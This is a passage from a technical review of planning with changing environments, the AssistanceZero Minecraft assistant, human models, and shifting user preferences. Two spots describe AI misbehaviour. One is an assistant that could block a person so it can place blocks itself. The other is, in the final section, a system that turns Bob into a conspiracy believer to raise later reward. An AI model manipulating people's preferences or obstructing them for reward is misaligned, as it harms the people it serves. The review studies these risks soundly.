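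All the test mazes closed at least one opening on the old route. Greedy search might do worse if the old route stayed open and a shortcut appeared elsewhere. The old route would still lead to the goal, so the estimates along it would stay high, and the planner would be unlikely to explore a shortcut that the network rated poorly.

### Keeping knowledge from one task to the next

Tree reuse is safe in these mazes because nothing moves once the agent has started. In *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks*, Zhang and Lan (2025) tested planners on a series of ten grid tasks with slightly different rewards and slipperiness. One planner kept building the same tree, so its averages still included simulations of earlier tasks. It did better at first than a planner that started a new tree for each task, but by the tenth task it earned 2.96 on average, compared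 with 4.39 for the planner that started afresh.

Their own method, LiZero, uses old results only to set an upper limit on how good an action can be in the new task:

limit = old value + L × distance between the tasks + allowance for sampling error

where L is 1 / (1 − γ). The planner scores each action by its usual UCT score or by this limit, whichever is lower. Suppose an action was worth 0.2 in an earlier task and the other two terms add 0.2. If the planner already knows an action worth 0.5, it doesn't need to try this one, because it can be worth at most 0.4. As the tasks become less similar, the limit rises and the old results matter less.

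LiZero earned a total reward of 59.0 over the first halves of the ten tasks, compared with 43.4 for starting afresh. It also reached a given level of reward three to four times faster than the other planners. But the tasks were very similar. The goals stayed in the same squares, their rewards varied only between 0.9 and 1, and the chance of slipping was never more than 10 per cent.

The distance between tasks is also an average over all possible transitions. A new opening in one wall would change only a few of the 2,500 combinations of square and move, so the average would hardly rise. The limit could then be lower than the true value of going through the opening, so the planner might overlook it.

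### When the model is out of date too

The planners in the tic-tac-toe, policy-augmented and maze studies searched with an accurate model of the new environment, except in some cart-pole tests where Pettet and colleagues added noise to the model. An assistant may not have such a model. In *NS-Gym*, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built test environments that change while the planner is acting, and compared planners that received information about the changes with planners that did not.

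In one cart-pole test, the pole got 0.1 kg heavier at every step. Plain search kept it up for an average of 703 steps with information about the changes and 149 without it. A policy-augmented planner with α = 0.25 averaged 1,392 steps with the information and 109 without it. AlphaZero averaged 204 with it and 251 without it, so the information did not help, possibly because its old network still guided the search.

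The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. In Cliff Walking with a single unannounced change, AlphaZero beat policy-augmented search in two of three settings, whereas Pettet and colleagues had found that policy-augmented search did better with an updated model and a tuned α. The two groups share several members, so the different results are more likely to come from the set-ups than from how each group ran the methods.

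*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for an environment that is known to have changed in some unknown way. The planner learns the new probabilities from its own moves, using a neural network that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Where it has little data or the outcomes seem very random, it plans for the worst possible outcome of each action. Elsewhere, it uses the learned probabilities.

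In one Cliff Walking test, the chance of moving in the intended direction fell from 70 to 40 per cent. The cautious planner scored 0.78, and plain search with the old model scored −0.52. Plain search with the true new probabilities scored 0.63, so the planner's caution must have helped as well as its learning. But caution can also lower the score. On a narrow bridge where movement had become perfectly reliable, the cautious planner scored 0.18, compared with 0.73 for plain search with the old model.

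A related approach is to prepare for a range of possible errors in the model. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, developed a tree search that allows for errors in both the simulator's dynamics and its rewards. They proved that the error in its value estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, about as fast as in standard tree search, so halving the error takes about four times as many simulations.

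### Hidden goals and human partners

None of these studies tested planning with a hidden goal or a human partner. An assistant's environment includes the person, so a correct model of a rearranged kitchen would also have to predict the person's actions, such as whether they still reach for the old cupboard out of habit.

Loop removal would also need to change. The maze method assumes that the agent can see everything and that each move always has the same result. In the two-goal kitchen example, waiting leaves the kitchen unchanged, so a planner that compared only the visible situation would treat waiting as a loop and delete it, even though waiting is how the assistant learns what the person wants.

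The planner could also compare beliefs, but this would not always work. If the person reaches for flour and then stock, the belief in bread returns to 0.6, so the planner would again detect a loop and delete the second wait, even though that wait might have shown the person reaching for flour a second time.

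## AssistanceZero and the Minecraft building game (2024 to 2026)

Laidlaw and colleagues designed AssistanceZero for problems with a hidden goal and a human partner, both of which the maze and cart-pole tests lacked. It extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts what the person wants and what they will do next. The building game that Laidlaw and colleagues used has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas most earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

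### The building game

A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types (including air). At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant can't see the blueprint and the players can't talk, so it has to infer the design from what the person does.

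Placing a block means choosing a cell and a block type, which gives each player more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. (Placing and breaking account for about 12,000. The rest are apparently for handing blocks to the other player, which is useful only in a version of the game where blocks are scarce.)

The reward parameters θ are the whole blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues took their blueprints from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built however they liked. They shrank the larger houses to fit and set some aside for testing. No assistant could consider 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses one by one, but houses have regular features such as straight walls, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. Some kinds of help also need less information than others. An assistant can dig out the foundation once it has seen the outline, but it needs to know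 much more to add the final decorations.

The reward at each step is the fall in the edit distance d, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the present grid into the blueprint:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s is the grid before the players act and s′ is the grid afterwards. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise correct blocks, but its text gives +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. If the assistant is 70 per cent sure that an empty cell needs stone, placing stone there earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

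This formula leaves out the person's effort. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whoever placed the blocks. The assistant gains by helping because rewards count for more when they come sooner. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a correct block counts for 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.36 after 20. This also makes the assistant short-sighted, because an episode can last 1,500 steps but a block placed 45 steps from now counts for only a tenth as much as one placed now.

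Mistakes are also easy to undo, since either player can break a wrong block and regain the lost point. The game is therefore a weak test of how an assistant behaves when its errors are permanent, such as pouring in an ingredient that ruins dinner.

### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free method. Model-free methods learn by trying actions rather than predicting their consequences. PPO makes actions that led to more reward than expected a little more likely. The researchers replaced the person with a fixed neural network that imitated human players, which turned the game into an assistance POMDP.

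PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. Without the blueprint, it didn't help the simulated person, who took 203 place and break actions with the PPO assistant and 200 alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant places a block that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, earning +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average reward is 0.2, but individual rewards vary so much that it takes about 100 attempts to distinguish that average from zero with any confidence. The shared reward also includes the results of the person's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly. The clearest pattern early in training is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learns to do little or nothing.

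The researchers tried to give PPO a clearer signal by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. They also added a training term that encourages the assistant to choose the right type of block. With both changes and no memory of earlier steps, the assistant built 7.2 per cent of the house, and the person took 191 actions.

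That was the best of 21 versions. Most of the others built between −5 and 3 per cent of the house, with a negative figure meaning that the assistant did more damage than good. Small differences between versions may not mean much, because one version appears twice in the paper, apparently with identical settings, and scores 3.5 per cent in one place and zero in the other.

Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO struggles because it has to learn what the goal is and how to act on it at the same time. But some of the 21 versions had a separate training term for predicting the blueprint, and this didn't help. In the best version, adding it cut the assistant's share from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. A prediction seems to help the assistant little unless something uses it to choose actions, as the search does in AssistanceZero.

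### Four outputs and five training terms

AssistanceZero's network takes the history h of states and actions so far. It has AlphaZero's policy and value heads and two new ones:

- The θ head gives a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- The human action head gives a probability for each thing the person might do next.

The network's input includes which player last changed each cell. This lets the network distinguish the person's blocks from the assistant's, so it can avoid treating the assistant's guesses as evidence about what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues dealt with the same risk by updating their robot arm's belief only from the user's inputs.

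Training reduces the sum of five terms, averaged over the steps of an episode:

L = D_KL(π_search ‖ π) + 0.01 (V − G)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ D_KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − log p(a_H | h)

The first two terms train the policy π and the value V as in AlphaZero, except that G, the discounted reward that followed, replaces the outcome of the game. The third and fifth terms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true blueprint or to the person's real next action a_H.

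The fourth term keeps the predicted blueprint close to p_old, the network's prediction when it originally played that step. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the θ head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The term's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 30 during training. Without the term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25 to 18 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory had a far larger effect, as a version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful.

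### One simulation, step by step

AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in tests, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time. Suppose the person has laid part of a row of stone, and the assistant is evaluating a move that adds stone at the near end.

1. The planner picks this action with the PUCT rule. Because there are so many actions, it first chooses a type, such as placing or moving, and then the cell and the block.
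2. It draws the person's next action from the human action head. In this simulation, the person places stone at the far end of the row.
3. It works out the new grid from the rules of the game.
4. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint. The θ head gives stone a probability of 0.7 at the near end, so the assistant's block is worth 0.4. After seeing the person's action, the θ head gives stone a probability of 0.95 at the far end, so the person's block is worth 0.9.
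5. The new history isn't in the tree yet, so the planner adds it and asks the value head for an estimate, say 6. It then passes 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.95 × 6 = 7 back up the tree and updates its averages.

The planner uses an updated prediction to value the person's block and the old prediction to value the assistant's. The person knows the blueprint, so their placing stone is evidence that stone belongs there. If the θ head had given stone a probability of only 0.6 at the far end, the person's block would have been worth 0.2 under the old prediction. The assistant's own action gives no evidence about the blueprint. Updating the prediction for the assistant's block would give the same result on average but add noise from the human action the planner sampled.

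POMCP draws one possible goal at the start of each simulation and treats it as true. AssistanceZero instead uses its network to make a new prediction of the blueprint at every new node of the search tree, where each node is a history. The person's simulated actions therefore change what the assistant believes later, so the search can in principle account for the value of information. But 20 simulations cover only a tiny share of the possible futures, so any credit for waiting to learn more has to come mostly from the value head.

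The θ head predicts each cell separately, so its output doesn't show how cells depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the head gives each wall cell a probability of 0.5 for each material, just as it would if each cell's material were chosen independently at random. This doesn't affect the reward estimate, because the edit distance is a sum over cells. A well-trained network still accounts for the dependence when it updates its predictions. After the person places one stone block, it raises the probability of stone for the entire wall.

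### A learned belief instead of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule requires a prior probability for every goal and a likelihood for every action under every goal. With 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, the goals can't even be listed. The θ head instead learns from examples to estimate the posterior over goals directly. The simulator chooses the blueprint, so the true θ is available as a training label even though it is hidden from the assistant.

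In the block-building task of Lazarski and Fisac, a side block from a perfectly rational person raised the belief that the person wanted the low shape from 0.25 to 0.4 by Bayes' rule. A network can learn the same figure from examples. Suppose it trains on 1,000 simulated episodes. In 250, the person wants the low shape and places a side block. In the other 750, the person wants the tall shape and places a side block in half of them, or 375. The low shape is the goal in 250 of the 625 episodes with a side block, and the training penalty is smallest when the network predicts that share, 0.4.

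A perfectly trained θ head would therefore give the same probabilities for each cell as Bayes' rule, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated person as the human model. Neither assumption is stored as a number that a designer could change. If half of all people turned out to want the low shape, a designer using the formula could set the prior to 0.5 and get 0.67 at once, while one using a network would have to retrain it or find a way to correct its output.

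Learned beliefs have an advantage when the person behaves unexpectedly. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that exact belief tracking can fail completely if a partner departs even slightly from the assumed policy, because no remaining hypothesis fits what happened. A network still produces an estimate, and they found that it often generalises well. AssistanceZero also recalculates its prediction from the whole history at every step, so it can't permanently lose the true goal the way a particle filter can. But the network's estimate for an unfamiliar history isn't guaranteed to be sensible, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the assistant helped, not how accurate its probabilities were.

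### Results with simulated people

The main test used 1,000 episodes with houses the assistant had not seen in training. The imitation network from the PPO experiments simulated the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
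| AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero reduced the person's work by 21 per cent, and more of the house got built. It trained on about 8.2 million steps of play, compared with 4.9 million for PPO, so some of the difference between them may come from longer training. The difference can't come from extra computation during the test, because the assistant did just as well when it followed only the policy head.

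This result differs from BetaZero's, whose policy head did much worse without search. One possible reason is that 20 simulations are too few to improve on a policy that has already learned from millions of searches. Another is that the assistant played with the same simulated person as in training. Hu and colleagues use search at test time mainly as a safeguard against unfamiliar partners, because a few steps of simulated play often expose a disastrous mistake. The AssistanceZero test without search does not show whether that safeguard would help with real people.

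### Choosing a model of the person

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers compared eight human models, all of which could see the blueprint:

- Two models learned only to maximise the reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model was approximately Boltzmann-rational.
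- Three models learned by behaviour cloning (BC), which means predicting the action a person took in each recorded situation. One used the solo episodes, one the assisted episodes, and one all 18.
- Three models used piKL, which adds search to each of the BC models.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to get programs that play well but still play like people. In its simplest form, it is the search from AlphaZero with an imitation of human players as the policy head. Such a search approximately finds the policy π that maximises

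Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − λ D_KL(τ ‖ π)

where τ is the imitation policy, and λ grows with the constant c in the PUCT rule. If two actions are worth about the same, the simulated person follows human habit. If one is much better, the simulated person tends to notice. A very large c gives pure imitation, and a c near zero gives pure reward-seeking.

In chess, Jacob and colleagues started from a network that correctly predicted 53.2 per cent of the moves of fairly strong amateurs. Adding a search of 50 simulations with c = 2 raised the accuracy to 54.3 per cent. With c = 0.5 the accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent, because the search strayed too far from human habits. In Go, the best setting raised the accuracy from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. With some settings, the search predicted people's moves better than the network alone and also won more than 90 per cent of games against it.

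The table compares four of the Minecraft models with the people in the recordings. Prediction error is the average of −log p over the actions people took when building alone, so lower is better.

| Model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| BC, all episodes | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
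| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's real action a probability of about 14 per cent, compared with about five in a million for the PPO model. The reward-seeking models build much faster than people and build differently, so an assistant that trains with them learns to read signals that people don't give.

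The BC model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. It learned only from situations that people got into, so once it makes a mistake that nobody in the recordings made, it has no example of how to recover, and each error makes the next more likely. A piKL model can recover because its search finds that breaking a wrong block earns a point. In Minecraft, unlike in chess and Go, the search made predictions slightly worse. The piKL model was still the better human model because its pace matched people's and it produced better assistants, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning against judging a human model by prediction alone.

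The match in speed came partly from tuning c. With c = 10, the simulated person had built 60 per cent of the house after five minutes, and with c = 50 only 36 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30. They also changed how the probabilities were calculated, because piKL would give a probability of zero to the many actions that the search never tries. They replaced the search's counts with an estimate of where the probabilities would settle after unlimited simulations, which gives every action some chance.

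The piKL models plan as though the assistant will do nothing, so any teaching in their behaviour must come from the recordings of people with a human helper. An assistant that trains with such a model is close to the literal assistant of the earlier sections, because it learns to interpret people who are mainly working on the task. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the finished assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, but their tests don't distinguish this from ordinary inference.

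### Unfamiliar partners

An assistant can become too well adapted to one simulated person. Hu and colleagues warn that it may discover odd actions that happen to make its partner play slightly better but would only confuse a human. To check for this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested it with all of them, for 100 episodes per pair. These are some of the average numbers of actions that the simulated person took, from the Laidlaw and colleagues conference version:

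| Simulated person in the test | Alone | Assistant trained with PPO model | With AlphaZero model | With BC model | With piKL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 389 | 401 | 434 | 529 | 450 |
| AlphaZero | 519 | 368 | 346 | 357 | 352 |
| BC, all episodes | 200 | 191 | 192 | 166 | 159 |
| piKL, all episodes | 250 | 230 | 215 | 204 | 183 |

(The BC and piKL assistants in the table trained with the models based on all 18 episodes.)

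The piKL assistant helped the BC person at least as much as the assistant trained with the BC model itself. It also reduced the work of both other piKL models. Assistants trained with reward-seeking models were much less useful to the more human-like models. But all eight assistants made things worse for the PPO person. The assistants generalised across people who built in roughly human ways, and less reliably to other people.

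The BC and piKL models also come from the same 18 recordings, so they are not independent samples of how people build. The test houses come from the same collection as the training houses, so they show that the assistant can help with a new house but don't show whether it can help with a bridge or a ship.

Hu and colleagues had used a similar method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Their model trained to imitate human players averaged 19.7 points out of 25 when playing with copies of itself, and the piKL versions averaged between 21.8 and 22.7. They then trained an agent to play with the piKL versions, penalizing it for departing from human habits. AssistanceZero has no such penalty. With search added at test time, the agent did better than human experts when each played with unfamiliar people of mixed skill. This is the strongest evidence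 outside Minecraft that training with a partner built from imitation and search prepares an agent for real people, although everyone in Hanabi knows the goal.

### The study with 16 people

Before turning to real players, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two assistants by imitation to compare with AssistanceZero. The first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict, without seeing the blueprint, what a person would do. It acted only when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate the human helper in the recordings. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, the stage of language-model training in which a model copies examples of good answers. They tried 540 combinations of settings for this assistant. The piKL person took 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

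Sixteen people then took part in the human study. Each received one house from the test set and built it five times: once for practice, and then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. People get faster as they learn a house, so the researchers balanced the order of the last four rounds across participants. Participants didn't know which helper they had. Laidlaw and colleagues say on their project page that none of the helpers, including the human, had seen the houses before.

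Because each person tried every condition, the comparison doesn't depend on whether one group happened to contain better players. Participants rated each helper on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also needed fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). This is good evidence that the assistant saved them some work, but with 16 participants, the amount is less certain.

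The assistant's responses to corrections particularly impressed participants. In one recording, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others, though it had no rule for doing so. Breaking one block at the top of a wall is evidence about the height of the whole wall, and once the θ head predicts air in place of the extra blocks, each one is worth a point to whoever removes it. In other recordings, the assistant dug out a foundation after the person had marked the outline, and continued a roof while the person worked elsewhere.

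The study gave the method a harder test than its first publication did. The abstract of that first publication, the workshop paper *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024), reports only that the method helped simulated people.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they didn't train an RLHF assistant. They explain that RLHF usually involves one agent, whereas this game has two. RLHF for language models also relies on comparing single replies to the same conversation, and the equivalent in the game would be comparing single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. They add that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language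 models.

These reasons explain why the standard recipe doesn't fit, but people could have compared short recordings of the assistant at work instead of single steps. The claim about fine-tuning is also hard to generalize. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine episodes of one human helper, while AssistanceZero trained for millions of steps with the true reward. The fine-tuned assistant's poor rating shows that imitation from so little data doesn't work in this game.

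The PPO results are better evidence about RLHF, because RLHF often uses PPO. Here PPO failed even with the exact reward, so it would probably not have done better with a reward estimated from people's judgements. But an RLHF assistant would normally start from the fine-tuned network, which has already learned something about building, whereas the PPO assistants were trained from scratch.

### Little human data and a known reward

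Eighteen episodes from five people is a very small dataset for learning how people build. The researchers expanded it by swapping block types at random, so that a recorded stone wall could also serve as an example of a wooden one. Without this, the BC model's prediction error rose from 1.89 to 2.41. Four of the five people had played Minecraft before, so the recordings provide little evidence about how beginners build.

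A more basic limit is that the training program must have access to the true goal of every simulated person. A computer can store a blueprint exactly and count how many blocks are wrong, but few of the things people want from an assistant are so easy to write down. The participants could also see the blueprint throughout, so the study didn't test what happens when someone is unsure what they want or changes their mind halfway through.

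The reward also covers only the finished house. Someone who enjoys building the roof may not want the assistant to complete it, but the assistant is rewarded for doing so. The robot-arm users who disliked Javdani and colleagues' faster system had a similar complaint, since the robot's list of goals left out how they wanted the task done.

### Follow-ups to late 2026

Laidlaw and colleagues published their code and models, but no independent group appears to have repeated the human study by December 2026. The most direct follow-up came from Gensyn, a company that develops networks for decentralised machine learning. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source Minecraft assistant based on AssistanceZero. After each episode, the program trains a new version of the assistant on a recording of the episode, so it can adapt to one player, whereas the assistant in the original study stayed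 the same for every player. Gensyn reports no measurements of whether the retraining helped, and *BlockAssist (Paused)* states that the company no longer maintains the program.

Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* applies the idea to programming exercises. A small trainable model decides when and how to help, and a fixed language model writes the code. The small model learns from which lines the user keeps, corrects or deletes. Gensyn calls CodeAssist a research prototype and gives no results for it either.

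*MindZero* (2026) tests similar help on a smaller scale. A person on a grid wants to join two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to guess which ones early enough to save time. Helping with the wrong pair and then switching can incur a large penalty, so guessing early is riskier than in the Minecraft game, where a wrong block loses one point.

In theoretical work on smaller games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure how far a pair of learners falls short of the best joint policy in hindsight, which assigns each player an action for each possible goal. Their algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent of that policy's reward (a factor of 1 − 1/e), minus an error that shrinks as the game is repeated. Cutting the average error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players share random numbers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, under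 standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor. The algorithms' running time grows with the number of states, so they are impractical for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, and AssistanceZero has no comparable guarantee.

Skill at Minecraft is no longer the obstacle. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes general-purpose agents whose instructions contained an objective but no strategy. The instructions also pointed them to the documentation for Mineflayer, a software library for controlling Minecraft characters. Because they were told the objective, their success doesn't show how well such agents would infer a house that only their human partner can see.

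## Preferences that change during the interaction (2024 to 2026)

The blueprint in the Minecraft game never changed, but someone cooking dinner may give up on the bread halfway and make soup instead. An assistant that treats θ as fixed will be slow to notice, because it still gives full weight to everything it saw earlier. Preferences can also drift over months. If the assistant's own actions can change them, it may get more reward by altering what the person wants than by helping them get it.

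### Why a settled belief reacts late

Suppose an assistant is 99.99 per cent sure that a person has goal A, and each action the person takes is nine times as likely under their true goal as under the alternative. The person then switches to goal B. The odds on A start at 9,999 to 1, and each action in line with B divides them by nine. After four such actions, the odds still favour A by about 1.5 to 1, and B becomes more likely only after the fifth. Each ninefold increase in the starting odds on A would delay this change by one more action.

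The assistant reacts sooner if its model allows for switching. Before applying Bayes' rule, it moves some of its belief from each goal to the others:

b′(θ′) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ′) Σ P(θ′ | θ) b(θ)

The sum runs over the goals the person may have had a moment ago, and P(θ′ | θ) is the chance of moving from θ to θ′. If goals never change, this is the plain Bayes' rule of the earlier sections. With a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, the belief in B passes one half after two actions:

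| Actions in line with B | Belief in B, fixed goal | Belief in B, 5% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The drawback is that the assistant's belief in A levels off at about 99.3 per cent, even if the person acts in line with A every time. An irreversible action might gain 10 points under A but lose 2,000 under B. At 99.99 per cent belief in A, the action gains 9.8 points on average. At 99.3 per cent it loses points on average, so an assistant that allows for switching will never take it.

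It also overreacts to mistakes. If someone who still wants A makes one mistake, the belief that they want B jumps from under 1 per cent to 35 per cent, and a second mistake in a row raises it to 84 per cent. A person who makes a mistake one time in ten will make two in a row about once in every hundred actions.

Answers also go out of date. An assistant that has just learned the goal for certain will be only 67 per cent sure of it after ten steps without new evidence. It may have to ask again, whereas one reliable answer would last the whole task if the goal were fixed.

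### Preferences that drift

When a preference drifts gradually, the assistant has no abrupt change to detect. Suppose the amount of salt a person likes rises by 0.02 grams per meal, and the assistant estimates it by averaging everything it has seen. After 100 meals, the estimate is about 1 gram too low. If each new meal instead counts for a tenth of the estimate, the lag settles at 0.18 grams. But this estimate relies mostly on recent meals, so its random error is about 2.3 times that of the plain average. HOP, the planner for stag hunts, uses the same kind of weighting to update its prior between episodes.

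Both remedies need a rate of change, and if the designer sets it too high, the assistant mistakes noise for a change in what the person wants. This is a risk in robotics. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) compares ways of inferring where the operator of a remote-controlled robot is trying to move it. One method, which keeps looking for new goals, recorded an average of about 210 goal switches in a task with a single goal.

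### Robots that watch for a switch

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses the switching formula in a robot that helps people assemble electrical connectors. The person lines up two parts and the robot pushes them together, so the robot has to predict which of several places the person's hand is heading for. It updates its belief 30 times a second and assumes a 99 per cent chance each time that the target is unchanged, which implies a new target about every three seconds.

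Such a belief changes quickly, so the researchers made the robot slower to act on it. The robot treats a part as being lined up only if the probability of one location stays above 0.8 for at least two seconds. If it infers that the person is reaching out to guide it by hand, it approaches but keeps checking, and backs off if the hand turns elsewhere.

Ten people used the robot with and without this check. In trials where the robot misread at least one reach, they finished in 178 seconds on average with the check and 202 without it, and used 9 joules guiding the robot instead of 20. The times varied a lot between trials. People rated how well the robot recognized when they wanted to guide it at 4.7 out of 5 with the check and 3.7 without. Steering the robot by hand throughout was much faster, at 64 seconds, but more tiring. The study didn't test a version that assumed a fixed target, so it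 can't show how much the switching model itself contributed.

A filter that discards old evidence can lose useful information. Someone who chops vegetables for a salad and then decides on stew has already done part of the new job. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a cooking robot that tries to infer which past actions still matter. It keeps several subsets of the person's actions and checks each against stored ways to make 30 recipes. When no subset fits any recipe, it infers that the person has switched dishes. It then looks for a new explanation, dropping the most specialised actions first, because a common step such as fetching fruit is more likely to belong to the new dish too.

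The robot also does the steps that many recipes share and leaves the person the steps that differ between recipes, which encourages the person to reveal the goal. Little of this work is wasted, because the shared steps are useful whichever of those recipes the person wants.

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot with simulated cooks on all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with an average of 28.7 steps per task. After the cook switched recipes, the robot settled on the right one sooner than a Bayesian filter that allowed for a switching goal, and the robot and cook wasted fewer steps. When the cook never switched, the two methods settled at about the same point, roughly halfway through the task. The robot had a longer memory than the filter and a way to draw out the cook's goal, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In the only test with a physical robot, one of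 the researchers played the cook.

### Language models and withdrawn requests

People often tell a language model that they have changed their minds, which should make the change easy to detect. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested models on customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer moved from one goal to another. To count as having recovered from a shift, a model only had to acknowledge the new goal and not hand the customer to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 per cent of the shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 per cent. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on the tasks themselves, at 70 per cent against 60.

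Newer models still had trouble with changing requests in 2026. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned problems with known answers into conversations that each ended with the original problem. In each conversation, the user added a detail twice, revised one twice and changed task twice. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent on school mathematics and from 86 to 80 per cent on software repairs. Some of this loss may come from receiving the problem in pieces, which would be hard even if the user never changed their mind.

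Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, more carefully separated the effect of changing requests from that of conversation length. Eight models got between 58 and 64 per cent of 125 tasks fully right when they received the final request directly, but only between 18 and 26 per cent when they had to recover it from a long conversation in which the user replaced and withdrew many requests. Length alone explained little of this loss. The average score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.78 for the direct request, 0.47 for the conversation with changes, and 0.73 for a control conversation of the same length in which the user stated the task at the start and then only confirmed it.

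Zhang and colleagues then added a separate program that keeps a list of the requests still in force, which raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47 on conversations of medium difficulty. Giving the models the exact final list raised it to 0.55, still far below 0.78. So the models often failed even with a correct list of what the user now wanted. Their input still included the old conversation, which may have contained plans and conclusions based on requests the user had since withdrawn.

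### When the assistant changes what the person wants

In all these cases the change comes from the person, and the assistant's task is to keep up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study assistants whose own actions can change it. Their model, the dynamic reward MDP, has a transition function that covers the person as well as the world:

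T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here, a is the assistant's action, and θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can judge the same event differently before and after a change. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows θ and exactly how it will change, so a better belief could not remove the difficulty.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later exposure at +100. He now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the designer has to decide which set counts.

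If the system judges each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because later gains soon outweigh the early loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. If the changed person can be more satisfied on average in the long run than the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective.

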